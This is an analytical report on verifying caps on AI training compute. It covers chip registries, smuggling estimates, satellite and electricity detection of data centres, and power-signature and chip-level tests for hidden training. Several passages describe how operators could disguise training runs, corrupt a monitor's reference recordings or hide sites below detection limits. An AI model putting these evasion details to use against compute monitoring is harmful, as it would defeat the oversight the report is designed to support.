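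The missing million is a guess, and the underlying data are too imprecise to confirm it. In April 2026 Epoch AI discovered that its *AI Chip Owners* had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, which had inflated the "other" category by about a million H100-equivalents, as much as the supposed gap. Epoch AI also has to infer most sales from company revenue, analysts' estimates and news reports, and most of the 90 per cent ranges in its *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two.

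The figures are also in H100-equivalents, a measure of computing capacity, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten refer to chips. The TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 averaged 2.5 H100-equivalents each, so a missing million H100-equivalents might be only 400,000 of those TPUs. New chips take time to install, and Epoch AI estimates that only about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation.

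Most of the "other" chips probably have ordinary owners. Epoch AI says the category includes small cloud companies, government-backed projects, national laboratories, and businesses that buy their own hardware. If the law required owners to declare their chips, regulators would quickly identify many of them. The biggest owners are even easier to identify, since Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

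Knowing who owns a chip does not establish where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI had identified the facilities housing only 15 per cent of the total. Customs records can at least narrow down the country. Epoch AI used them to estimate that 72 per cent of AI computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips.

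The account is also a year old, and this market grows quickly. Voronoi's figures imply that the main vendors shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. If that continued, vendors sold roughly another 22 million in the first nine months of 2026, bringing the total to about 42 million. If 5 per cent were still unaccounted for, the gap would now be about two million.

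A million missing H100-equivalents, gathered in one cluster and running at 40 per cent utilisation, would perform 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s. They would reach 10^27 FLOP in about 29 days and 10^24 FLOP in 42 minutes.

Gathering a million H100-equivalent chips without anyone noticing would be very hard. The site would draw about a gigawatt, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100-equivalents. The world's largest data centre had about 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, and although Epoch AI finds that the record doubles every seven months, a site with a million would still be among the biggest today. The buyer would also have to deal with many sellers. A Chinese vendor told the New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 banned chips at a time, and at 300 per order a million chips would take more than 3,000 orders. Any of those sellers, or the people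 who moved and installed the chips, could expose the project.

These obstacles do not protect a low cap, since a single order of 300 H100s would be enough to break one of 10^24 FLOP.

### What smuggling reveals about existing records

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and smuggling since then shows how poorly governments can follow chips after a sale. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said that BIS had no reliable way of knowing where chips would end up after export.

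The estimate matches Epoch AI's central figure of 466,000 chips, or about 660,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reached that figure by blending two estimates. For the first, it added up the publicly alleged cases, about 157,000 chips, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents. For the second, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers inside China by the amount each sold, which gave about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

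The result depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that authorities and journalists have found about a quarter of all smuggling, but considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. It bases the assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, also gave a wide range for 2024 alone, from 10,000 to several hundred thousand smuggled chips, with a median estimate of 140,000.

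In the largest case so far, US prosecutors charged three people connected to the server maker Super Micro Computer in March 2026, including one of its founders. The indictment alleges that they conspired to ship $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips to Chinese customers in 2024 and 2025. FDD (2026), another think tank, points out that the indictment does not name the company. The allegations have not been proved in court, and some of the servers may never have reached China.

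Epoch AI estimates that the chips in this case were equivalent to about 141,000 H100s. A single buyer with all of them could have reached 10^27 FLOP in about seven months. According to the indictment, the company that ordered the servers lacked the capacity to store or use so many servers. A registry that required proof of installation might have exposed this within weeks of the first large delivery. BIS put a hold on shipments to the company, but the public learned of the allegations only much later, when prosecutors filed charges.

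Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company suspected of diverting chips to China, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 does not prove that anyone smuggled chips, but investigators can use it to decide where to look and roughly how many chips to look for. A registry would allow this kind of chip accounting for every large owner, including those that journalists have not investigated.

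A registry would need repeat visits after the check at installation, at least for buyers that inspectors had other reasons to doubt. Epoch AI's list of alleged smuggling cases includes a $120 million order for 2,400 chips, so large that Nvidia had to send staff to confirm that the buyer had installed the equipment properly.

Investigators have also used trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own admissions and overseas inspections, according to Tavenner. US authorities have put location trackers in shipments they thought smugglers might divert, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Malaysia's trade minister said in an interview reported by Fortune (2025) that US authorities had asked the country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips that arrived there.

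Most of these cases were discovered after the chips had moved. Epoch AI observes that detecting shipments is easier than intercepting them, because catching a repeat offender once can reveal years of earlier shipments. Learning about a shipment a year later helps prosecutors but is much less useful for enforcing a cap, because the buyer may already have finished training.

Smuggling may make a registry's prospects look worse than they are. Existing export rules generally do not require owners to report where their chips are after a sale, and a registry would mainly add this requirement. Many buyers of smuggled chips want them for work that a cap would allow, so the black market would lose many customers if a treaty let these buyers own chips openly in exchange for declaring them.

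### Purchase and payment records

Purchase records can reveal undeclared chips, and investigators can often read them without the buyer's help. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. In trade data from 2023 to 2025, it found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. These are tiny fractions of the estimated total, and C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem. Still, the ability to find small purchases is useful, because the enforcer of a cap of 10^24 FLOP would need to detect a purchase of a few hundred chips.

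Customs statistics can reveal larger flows because the exporting and importing countries each record the same trade. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it does not show who bought the chips or which buildings they are in. Epoch AI published the analysis in September 2026, months after the period it covers.

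Chip purchases also leave payment records, but only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared use financial intelligence. The size of the payments depends heavily on the cap. Two of Epoch AI's smuggling cases imply a price of about $25,000 per H100. At that price, the 290,000 chips that could reach 10^27 FLOP in 100 days would cost more than $7 billion, which would be hard to hide from banks, auditors and tax authorities. The 290 chips that could reach 10^24 FLOP in the same time would cost about $7 million, an unremarkable purchase for a medium-sized company.

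For smaller purchases, the buyer's identity may reveal more than the price. Avellar recommends that exporters look for hidden owners and compare a customer's declared use of the chips with its real line of business. AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. A seller might reasonably have asked why a drug maker needed them. Such checks work best before the sale and do not show what happens to the chips afterwards.

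### Chips sold before the registry begins

A registry started tomorrow would record almost every new chip but none of the tens of millions already sold. Scher and colleagues propose reconstructing the record of those older chips from several years of sales records and comparing these with owners' declarations. They rate the method as very useful to a country's own authorities for finding clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents or more, but only somewhat useful for clusters of 100 or fewer. To bring in the smaller owners, they suggest offering to buy chips or to house them in monitored facilities, perhaps with subsidised electricity.

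Sales records are even more useful to foreign inspectors, because a government cannot easily erase another country's ledgers. Scher and colleagues argue that even a classified programme probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. This argument applies well to chips from Nvidia or AMD, but it is much weaker for a Chinese state project that uses Huawei chips, since the same government has power over both the seller and the buyer. Inspectors could check samples of the sales data instead of all of it, which would better protect commercial secrets.

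Second-hand sales make old chips harder to follow. AI hardware lasts several years, and Epoch AI believes many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still in use. The trade is unusually visible in China because selling banned American chips is legal there. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors, and CNAS found online listings that offered hundreds of chips or more. If a treaty outlawed unregistered sales, sellers would probably hide them, so an enforcer should use the open listings to trace as many chips as it can before the ban.

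Neither Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis nor Epoch AI's counts cover consumer chips, such as the graphics cards in gaming computers. Registering every card would mean keeping records on millions of households for very little benefit. A registry could instead require shops and distributors to report bulk purchases. That would leave out cards people already own, a gap that would matter more if training methods improved enough to use scattered consumer hardware.

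The market is growing fast enough that new chips will soon outnumber old ones, so tracing the old ones may not be worth the effort. Epoch AI says that the last two years of sales would make up a large majority of total computing capacity even if no chip ever wore out. If growth continued at 2.5-fold per year, vendors would sell about 80 million H100-equivalents in 2027, compared with just over 50 million in all the years through 2026. A registry of new chips alone would then cover most of the world's capacity after one year.

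But a cap sets an absolute amount of compute, and a hidden cluster can do just as much training after other people buy more chips. The forecast also assumes that production continues. Scher and colleagues and Al Ramiah and colleagues both propose limits on chip production, under which the old stock could remain a large share of the total for years. MIRI therefore has the better argument on tracing existing chips. The growth figures are a good reason to start registering new chips immediately, since each quarter of delay currently adds around 10 million H100-equivalents to the stock that will need tracing.

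The lower the cap, the more complete the tracing must be. Reaching 10^27 FLOP in 100 days would take 290,000 H100-equivalents, about one in every 180 of the roughly 50 million sold by the end of 2026. Good sales records and a strict duty to declare chips might leave a smaller share than that untraced. For a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the enforcer could miss only one in 180,000, and commercial records are unlikely to be that accurate.

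## Finding undeclared data centres by satellite and electricity use

Chips that are missing from the sales records still need a building, a lot of electricity and cooling equipment. An enforcer can look for these with satellites, aircraft and electricity companies' records. Satellites are especially useful between rival states because one state can observe another without its permission.

### What a data centre looks like from outside

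The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes the visible features of sites that draw at least 50 to 100 megawatts (MW). The main hall is usually the largest building in the area and often has a flat, pale roof. A substation brings in power from the grid. In the United States it is typically an open concrete lot full of metal frames and transformers, and transmission lines may lead to it. Backup generators stand in rows along the hall's walls.

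Cooling equipment is often the best clue that a building is a data centre, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Cooling towers have round fans several feet across, while air-cooled chillers are long boxes with many smaller fans. A building of similar size with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

A data centre's construction is easier to track than its operation. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have ten-metre pixels, which are sharp enough to show land clearing and new buildings. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, so an enforcer that notices one early has plenty of time to ask what it is for. Images can also expose false statements. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete, but an image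 from 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations.

Thermal images can help show whether a finished site is running. SatVu (2025), a company that sells such images, released one that shows the cooling systems and substations of a large bitcoin mining site in Texas. The method's main weakness is that heat alone doesn't show whether a site runs bitcoin miners or AI chips, since both produce it. Scher and Thiergart doubt that ordinary satellite images can distinguish AI data centres from other kinds either.

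Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, and from an angle. In spring 2025, photographs from a flight over xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis showed 35 gas turbines, although the company had been offered permits for only 15. But aircraft need permission to enter a country's airspace, which a government hiding a data centre can refuse.

### Epoch AI's census

Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers project is the most detailed public attempt to locate the world's AI chips. According to its *Methodology*, researchers find candidate sites through news reports, company announcements, social media and existing databases, then examine satellite images, company documents and local permits. Air-quality permits are particularly informative because backup generators burn diesel, so applications normally list the number of generators and the power each can supply.

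To estimate a site's size, the researchers identify the type of cooling equipment, count the units and use this formula:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computers, and the overhead allows for heat from other equipment. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly what a permit stated. They then use what they know about the owner's purchases to work out how many chips that much power could run.

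Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. When the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model's estimate was 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

The census has grown quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 15 per cent for the share of chips at identified sites dates from the project's launch in November 2025, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* counted about 2.5 million H100-equivalents at 13 American sites, out of roughly 15 million worldwide. By 3 December 2026 the estimated share had risen to 46 per cent (90 per cent confidence range: 30 to 79 per cent). Epoch AI now lists 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts. The largest by computing capacity,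 SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

The project has also estimated the size of sites in less open countries. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest. That is about 78,000 H100-equivalents, which would take about a year to reach 10^27 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation.

The census is a weaker test of whether anyone could find a secret cluster than these numbers suggest. Most entries started with something the owner or a journalist had published, and hardly any of the owners were hiding. The missing 54 per cent is mostly not hidden either, because the researchers prioritise the biggest sites and leave out most of those that opened before 2024.

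The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, but a few of Epoch AI's discoveries are encouraging. Knowing only that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI searched images of the area and recognised the buildings. While looking for a Meta site in Ohio, it came across data centres belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

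Searching all of China would require images of 9.6 million square kilometres. One set would cost about $144 million at $15 per square kilometre, the lowest commercial price the Federation quotes. A government could afford that, but it would need software to examine the images, and the Federation describes automatic detection of data centres as still mostly conceptual.

### How small a site can satellites find?

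One small experiment has tried automatic detection. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published a program that classifies images by whether they show a data centre. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre in the sample with a power capacity above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and one of the two smallest was labelled a small university cluster.

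Four sites are too few to establish a limit. A program that could find half of all small data centres would still miss all four about 6 per cent of the time. The misses also leave a gap between 3.2 and 10 MW, and detection might fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 MW, rests on this single analysis. They add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

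However, there are physical reasons to expect a limit of roughly that size. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the cooling equipment and electricity use of three sizes of data centre with those of ordinary buildings.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | How common the equipment is in the US | Data centres worldwide with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | cooling towers on 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 m², 3% of smaller ones | 335 to 1,325 |
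| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | central chillers on 3% of commercial buildings, with 19% of floor space | between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | small air-conditioning units | packaged units on 43% of commercial buildings, with 58% of floor space | 10,000 to 30,000 |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space, so a large array of cooling towers beside it looks out of place. The size of the array matters because 3 per cent of America's smaller commercial buildings, or well over 100,000, have similar cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses the same kind of chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive equipment outside.

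Some data centres that use a lot of power are still hard to recognise in satellite images. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power. Analysts can still look for the substation and generators.

All of this assumes the owner is not trying to hide the data centre. If the owner is hiding it, Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can confidently rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They stress that this judgement is very uncertain.

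### The lowest cap that imagery could police

The smallest site that satellites can reliably detect limits how low a cap can be enforced this way. If they find every site above a certain size, the largest training run they could miss is one that fits in a site just below it. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents at 40 per cent utilisation could complete a run of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. The table gives the totals for other sizes and durations.

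| Largest site that satellites could miss | 100 days | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 3.5 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 3.8 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 3.8 × 10^27 |

If no one is concealing anything, imagery could therefore be used to enforce a cap of 10^27 FLOP, which a site with 10,000 chips would need about eight years to reach. It could not be used to enforce the cap of 10^25 FLOP that Al Ramiah and colleagues mention, which the same site would reach in 29 days, or MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP, which it would reach in three days.

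Deliberate concealment makes the result much worse. A hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would pass 10^27 FLOP in less than ten months, so satellites alone could not guarantee compliance with even the highest cap that anyone has proposed in detail. Training in 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation would double every total in the table.

Better chips will also raise the lowest cap that can be enforced with imagery, even if satellites remain just as good at finding a 10 MW site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the Omaha site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. At those ratios, 10 MW supports about 8,400 H100-equivalents today but would support nearly 23,000 in 2028, enough to perform 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP in a year.

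The calculation treats each site separately, but a violator who could train one model across several sites would not need a large one.

### Electricity records

Utilities know which customers use the most power, and most utilities are accountable to a government. A data centre tends to draw about the same amount of power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. An investigator could search a utility's records for large, steady loads and then check satellite images to see what is at each site. A site with no visible reason to use so much power, such as a plain shed drawing 10 MW, would be worth visiting.

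The energy a training run at the cap would use depends on where the cap is set. At about one kilowatt per H100 and 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10^27 FLOP uses around 700 gigawatt-hours, while a run of 10^24 uses 0.7 gigawatt-hours, about as much as 65 American homes use in a year. Wasil and colleagues suggest converting a site's energy use into a rough count of operations, but expect that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations. They note that economists have compared China's electricity use with its reported growth to look for exaggeration. National totals would be useless for enforcing a cap, however, because even the 10^27 run would use less than 0.01 per cent of China's annual electricity consumption.

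Many innocent customers also have steady loads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. The average mine could therefore draw as much power as 75,000 H100s. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock. Steady loads of 1 MW also include cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges, and at 0.1 MW the United States alone has millions of comparable customers.

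Official surveys could reduce the number of sites that need investigating. In November 2026, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed an annual survey of data centres of 1 MW or more. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the survey would cover about 1,400 filers and that the public can comment until 26 January 2027. According to *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, it would start in 2027 and include campuses whose buildings share power and cooling.

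In 2024 the agency used emergency powers to survey cryptocurrency miners, but stopped after two companies sued, as Kearney reports for Reuters. It has since moved carefully, starting with voluntary pilot studies for which it identified 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC (EIA, 2026).

The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive has required operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report their energy use every year since 2024. It exempts data centres used only for defence or civil protection. This is a serious gap for enforcing a compute cap, because a military laboratory is one of the likelier places for a secret project.

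The owner of a forbidden cluster is unlikely to fill in these forms honestly, so an enforcer could take a utility's list of steady loads, remove the data centres that filed a return and the factories and hospitals it can identify, and investigate the rest. This applies the method of chip accounting to electricity. The 1 MW threshold would suit a cap of 10^25 FLOP fairly well, since a site of 1,000 H100-equivalents needs almost ten months to reach that cap. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the enforcer would also need to find sites a tenth of that size.

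A second American list would cover only customers that use 50 MW or more. 商傳媒 reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved a requirement for utilities to report these customers to a large-load register. A 50 MW site with 50,000 H100s would take about 19 months to reach 10^27 FLOP, so the register could be a useful start for enforcing a high cap.

Utility records miss power that a data centre generates for itself, which is increasingly common at legitimate sites. If the site burns gas, however, its exhaust may be detectable by satellite. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) used a NASA satellite instrument to measure nitrogen oxide emissions from the gas turbines that power Colossus 2. They averaged two weeks of hourly observations, corrected for the wind, and first detected the plume in December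 2025, soon after the turbines started. After February 2026 the emissions averaged about 870 kilograms an hour, roughly 19 times the rate expected from the site's permit.

The method could not have detected emissions at the permitted level, and the researchers already knew where to look. It is therefore better for checking a suspected site than for finding one. Instruments that pick up vibration or noise from cooling equipment are also better for checking, because someone has to place them near the building.

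### Following up a suspicion abroad

A foreign enforcer has fewer sources, because a rival government can withhold utility records and survey returns. The enforcer can still use satellites, which a treaty could make more effective. Wasil and colleagues suggest commitments like those in the START nuclear treaties, in which each side promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring. New START, which expired in February 2026, also banned concealment that would impede it. If a compute treaty had a similar clause, an enforcer could treat deliberate concealment as a violation without first proving what a building contained.

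Baker and colleagues point out that satellite images are most useful if inspectors can follow them up. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses such images to check what states declare about their nuclear activities and to plan its inspections. For sites of 10 MW or more, an enforcer might have at most a few thousand candidate buildings worldwide, and could rule out most of them using public records before asking for access. At 1 MW, the candidates include ordinary hospitals and hotels, and few governments would let foreign inspectors into those because of a satellite image alone.

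## Checking what a known data centre is running

An enforcer that has located a data centre still has to find out what its chips are doing. The owner may declare that the site only runs models for users, which a training cap allows, while using some of the chips to train a forbidden model. The same chips can do both, and a monthly electricity bill shows little more than how busy they were. The enforcer therefore needs more detailed measurements, and has to decide how far to trust the equipment and people that supply them.

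### The rhythm of training

During a large training run, the power draw of the whole cluster rises and falls about once a second. In each step, thousands of chips process their shares of a batch of data, then exchange results so that they all update the model in the same way. They draw about 30 per cent less power while exchanging results than while calculating. Because every chip waits for the slowest one, they all go through this cycle together.

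When a data centre is serving users, its power draw may vary just as much, but not at any particular frequency. The software adds new requests to each batch and removes finished ones at every step, and new prompts arrive at random, so the amount of work changes irregularly.

The researchers behind *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* turned this difference into a test:

1. A meter records the site's power draw for five minutes.
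2. Software cuts the recording into overlapping 16-second frames. In each frame, it measures how strongly the power oscillates at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second.
3. The software looks for the strongest oscillation that persists from frame to frame. It lets the frequency drift, but subtracts a penalty for each change.
4. If the average score is above a threshold, the software flags the recording as training.

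The third step matters because a real run's rhythm drifts, for instance when a chip overheats or a network link gets congested. The method comes from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves.

The researchers simulated a data centre in which one large job used 90 per cent of the computing power and eight small training jobs used the rest. They set the threshold so that the test wrongly flagged 1 per cent of recordings in which the large job was serving users. The test caught at least 96 per cent of recordings in which the large job was undisguised training, however much the rhythm drifted. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98 per cent of steady runs, but only 59 per cent of runs whose rhythm drifted slightly.

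The meter has to take at least two readings per second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading per second, the test caught only a third of training runs. Utilities' usual records, with a reading every 15 minutes or every hour, would not show the rhythm.

A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so a 1 per cent error rate would produce about three false alarms a day at an honest site. The researchers therefore also combined evidence from successive recordings, which reduced false alarms to between one and two a day per thousand honest sites. Within a day, this version of the test caught 87 per cent of runs that used the most effective disguise they tried. In small-scale experiments, training with that disguise took 93 per cent more compute to produce an equally good model. Another disguise took 267 per cent more, and within six hours the test caught every run that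 used it.

If those efficiency losses hold for large models, a disguised run would have to use almost twice the cap before its model was better than one trained openly at the cap. But the experiments used a model with only 30 million parameters. Detection speed is also a problem under a low cap. The test caught three-quarters of the best-disguised runs within six hours, but a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40 per cent utilisation needs just seven hours to reach 10^24 FLOP.

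### Limits of the power test

Nobody has tried the test on a real data centre, though the researchers plan to test it on real clusters. The simulated training follows published measurements, but operators keep detailed power data from large sites secret. The simulation of serving is less certain, because the researchers built it themselves and have not checked it against measurements.

The test also detects a regular rhythm, which loads other than training can produce. The researchers tried five such loads, including a chip's own power controller and user requests that arrived at fixed intervals. More elaborate versions of the test wrongly classified each of them as training at least 97 per cent of the time. A site that is only processing a long queue of documents in bulk might be misclassified too. An enforcer could keep a list of the harmless oscillations at each site, as gravitational-wave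 observatories do for their instruments, but it would have to inspect the site to compile the list.

Some sites may install batteries or other equipment that smooths their power draw to protect the grid. The enforcer would then need a second meter between that equipment and the chips. The test covers only synchronous training, in which all the chips work in step.

The test's biggest limitation for enforcing a cap is that the rhythm does not indicate the size of a training run. Every proposed cap allows some training, and a permitted run has the same rhythm as a forbidden one. The test would therefore work best under a treaty that reserved some sites for serving users and confined all permitted training to other sites, where inspectors could examine it more closely.

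### Measuring closer to the chip

Measurements of single chips contain more detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings per second. They recorded 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. From five seconds of data, their software distinguished training, serving and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model's parameters. Disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. With an added check for the dip, the software caught at least 98 per cent of runs that used the disguise that was hardest to detect.

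Rahman and Tajdari's software reads the chip's own counters. It performed worst after they let the simulated violator study an earlier version of the detector. Disguised runs on several chips at once were much easier to catch, with detection rates of at least 99.6 per cent, partly because the chips have to exchange data.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) recorded the supply current of an H200 doing the work its operator had declared, then flagged anything that looked different, instead of teaching software to recognise training. The method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 separately monitored chips would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so a real system would have to combine readings from many chips before alerting an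 inspector.

The monitor's reliability depends on the reference recordings. If they leave out a kind of work that the operator has declared, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, which reveal the mistake. But an operator who corrupts the recordings can cause the monitor to miss training with no sign of a fault. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, spread them over several days and regularly run known training to check that the alarm still works. The experiment covered three kinds of declared work with one small model, whereas a commercial site may serve dozens of models under constantly changing demand.

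| Study | What it measures | Tested on | Undisguised training | Hardest disguise tested | What the enforcer has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* | power draw of a site | simulated data | at least 96% caught | 87% caught within a day | its own meter |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | current in a chip's supply cable | one chip | 97% accuracy | at least 98% caught with the added check | its own probe, and staff who guard it |
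| Kimpson | the same current, compared with declared work | one chip | at least 99.9% caught | at least 99.9% caught | its own probe and the reference recordings |
| Rahman and Tajdari | the chip's own counters | up to eight chips at a time | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% caught | the chip, and whoever controls its software |

The detection rates in the table are not directly comparable, because the studies used different disguises and counted successes differently. Kimpson, for example, did not test the disguise that had worked best against the other two chip-level methods. The last column is a better guide to which method suits which enforcer. The chip's counters suit a cloud provider checking a customer, but not a foreign inspector, because a chip's owner can falsify them.

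Probes avoid that problem but need access to every server they monitor. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise monitoring might take one sensor per chip, or millions of sensors in total. One sensor per rack would be much cheaper but less accurate.

### Counting the operations

A cap limits an amount of computation, so the enforcer would ideally count operations. Electricity seems a natural way to do it, since every operation uses some:

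energy used = energy per operation × number of operations + overhead

A meter shows only total energy use. Energy per operation depends on the type of arithmetic, the data and the chip's voltage, and the overhead varies too. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements from Nvidia A100 chips to calculate that hidden work within this uncertainty could amount to between 41 and 116 per cent of the site's peak capacity for its declared type of arithmetic. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because chips do some types of arithmetic faster than others. At a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, even the lower figure would reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours.

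If the enforcer also re-runs the declared work under known conditions and restricts how the site operates, the limit on hidden work falls to 5.9 per cent in the best case. The same site would need about two days to reach 10^24 FLOP in secret, and more than five years to reach 10^27. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the meter is perfect and that the declared work took place.

The enforcer can check that last assumption by re-running a sample of the work. The operator keeps records of its code, data and results, including copies of the model at regular points during permitted training. The enforcer picks segments at random, repeats them on a separate "trusted cluster" and checks whether the results roughly match. If 5 per cent of the segments were false, a sample of 59 would include at least one false segment about 95 per cent of the time. At a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents and 40 per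 cent utilisation, 5 per cent of the work would reach 10^24 FLOP in about six days, so the enforcer would need a new sample at least that often.

In this arrangement, the operator needs to know that its models and customers' data will not leak, and the enforcer needs to know that nobody has tampered with the chips that do the checking. Baker and colleagues suggest that the enforcer supply and secure the cluster's machines, and that the operator supervise their use and control all communication with the outside. They warn that operators might fake results that pass a simple comparison, and list better tests for such fakes as an open research problem.

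Even a perfect match shows only that the declared work took place, and the chips may have done other work too. Network taps, which copy a random sample of the data passing between machines, could help detect it by letting analysts check whether the traffic fits the declared work. If an operator says a site only serves users, thousands of its chips should not be exchanging training updates every second.

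Technicians could add taps to the links between racks or servers fairly easily. The links between individual chips are harder to tap because they often run through proprietary hardware, sometimes in the same package as the chip, and manufacturers would have to redesign that hardware. Taps that capture only part of the traffic would be better as a supplement to re-running than as proof on their own. Taps are also useless on encrypted traffic unless the operator shares the key. Operators may fear that a tap is a spying device, so Baker and colleagues want both sides to agree on a simple, open design and take apart a random sample of the devices.

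### Inspectors and the power switch

An inspector cannot tell by looking at a rack of chips whether it is training a model. Resident inspectors would be more useful for protecting the equipment that can detect training. They could examine the seals on meters and taps, review camera footage, witness reference recordings, and compare the building with its plans to check for hidden rooms. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does similar work at nuclear sites. Inspectors who live nearby could also respond to an alarm within minutes. Host governments can limit the risk of spying by having their own staff accompany inspectors, as they have in nuclear arms control for decades.

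If the enforcer cannot verify what chips are doing, it can only switch them off and check that they stay off. Checking that chips are off is much easier than identifying a type of computation, because chips without power cannot compute. A site built for 100 megawatts that draws less than one could not be running more than about 1,000 H100s, which would need 29 days to reach 10^24 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. Inspectors would have to seal the backup generators as well as the grid connection, and make sure nobody moved the chips to another site.

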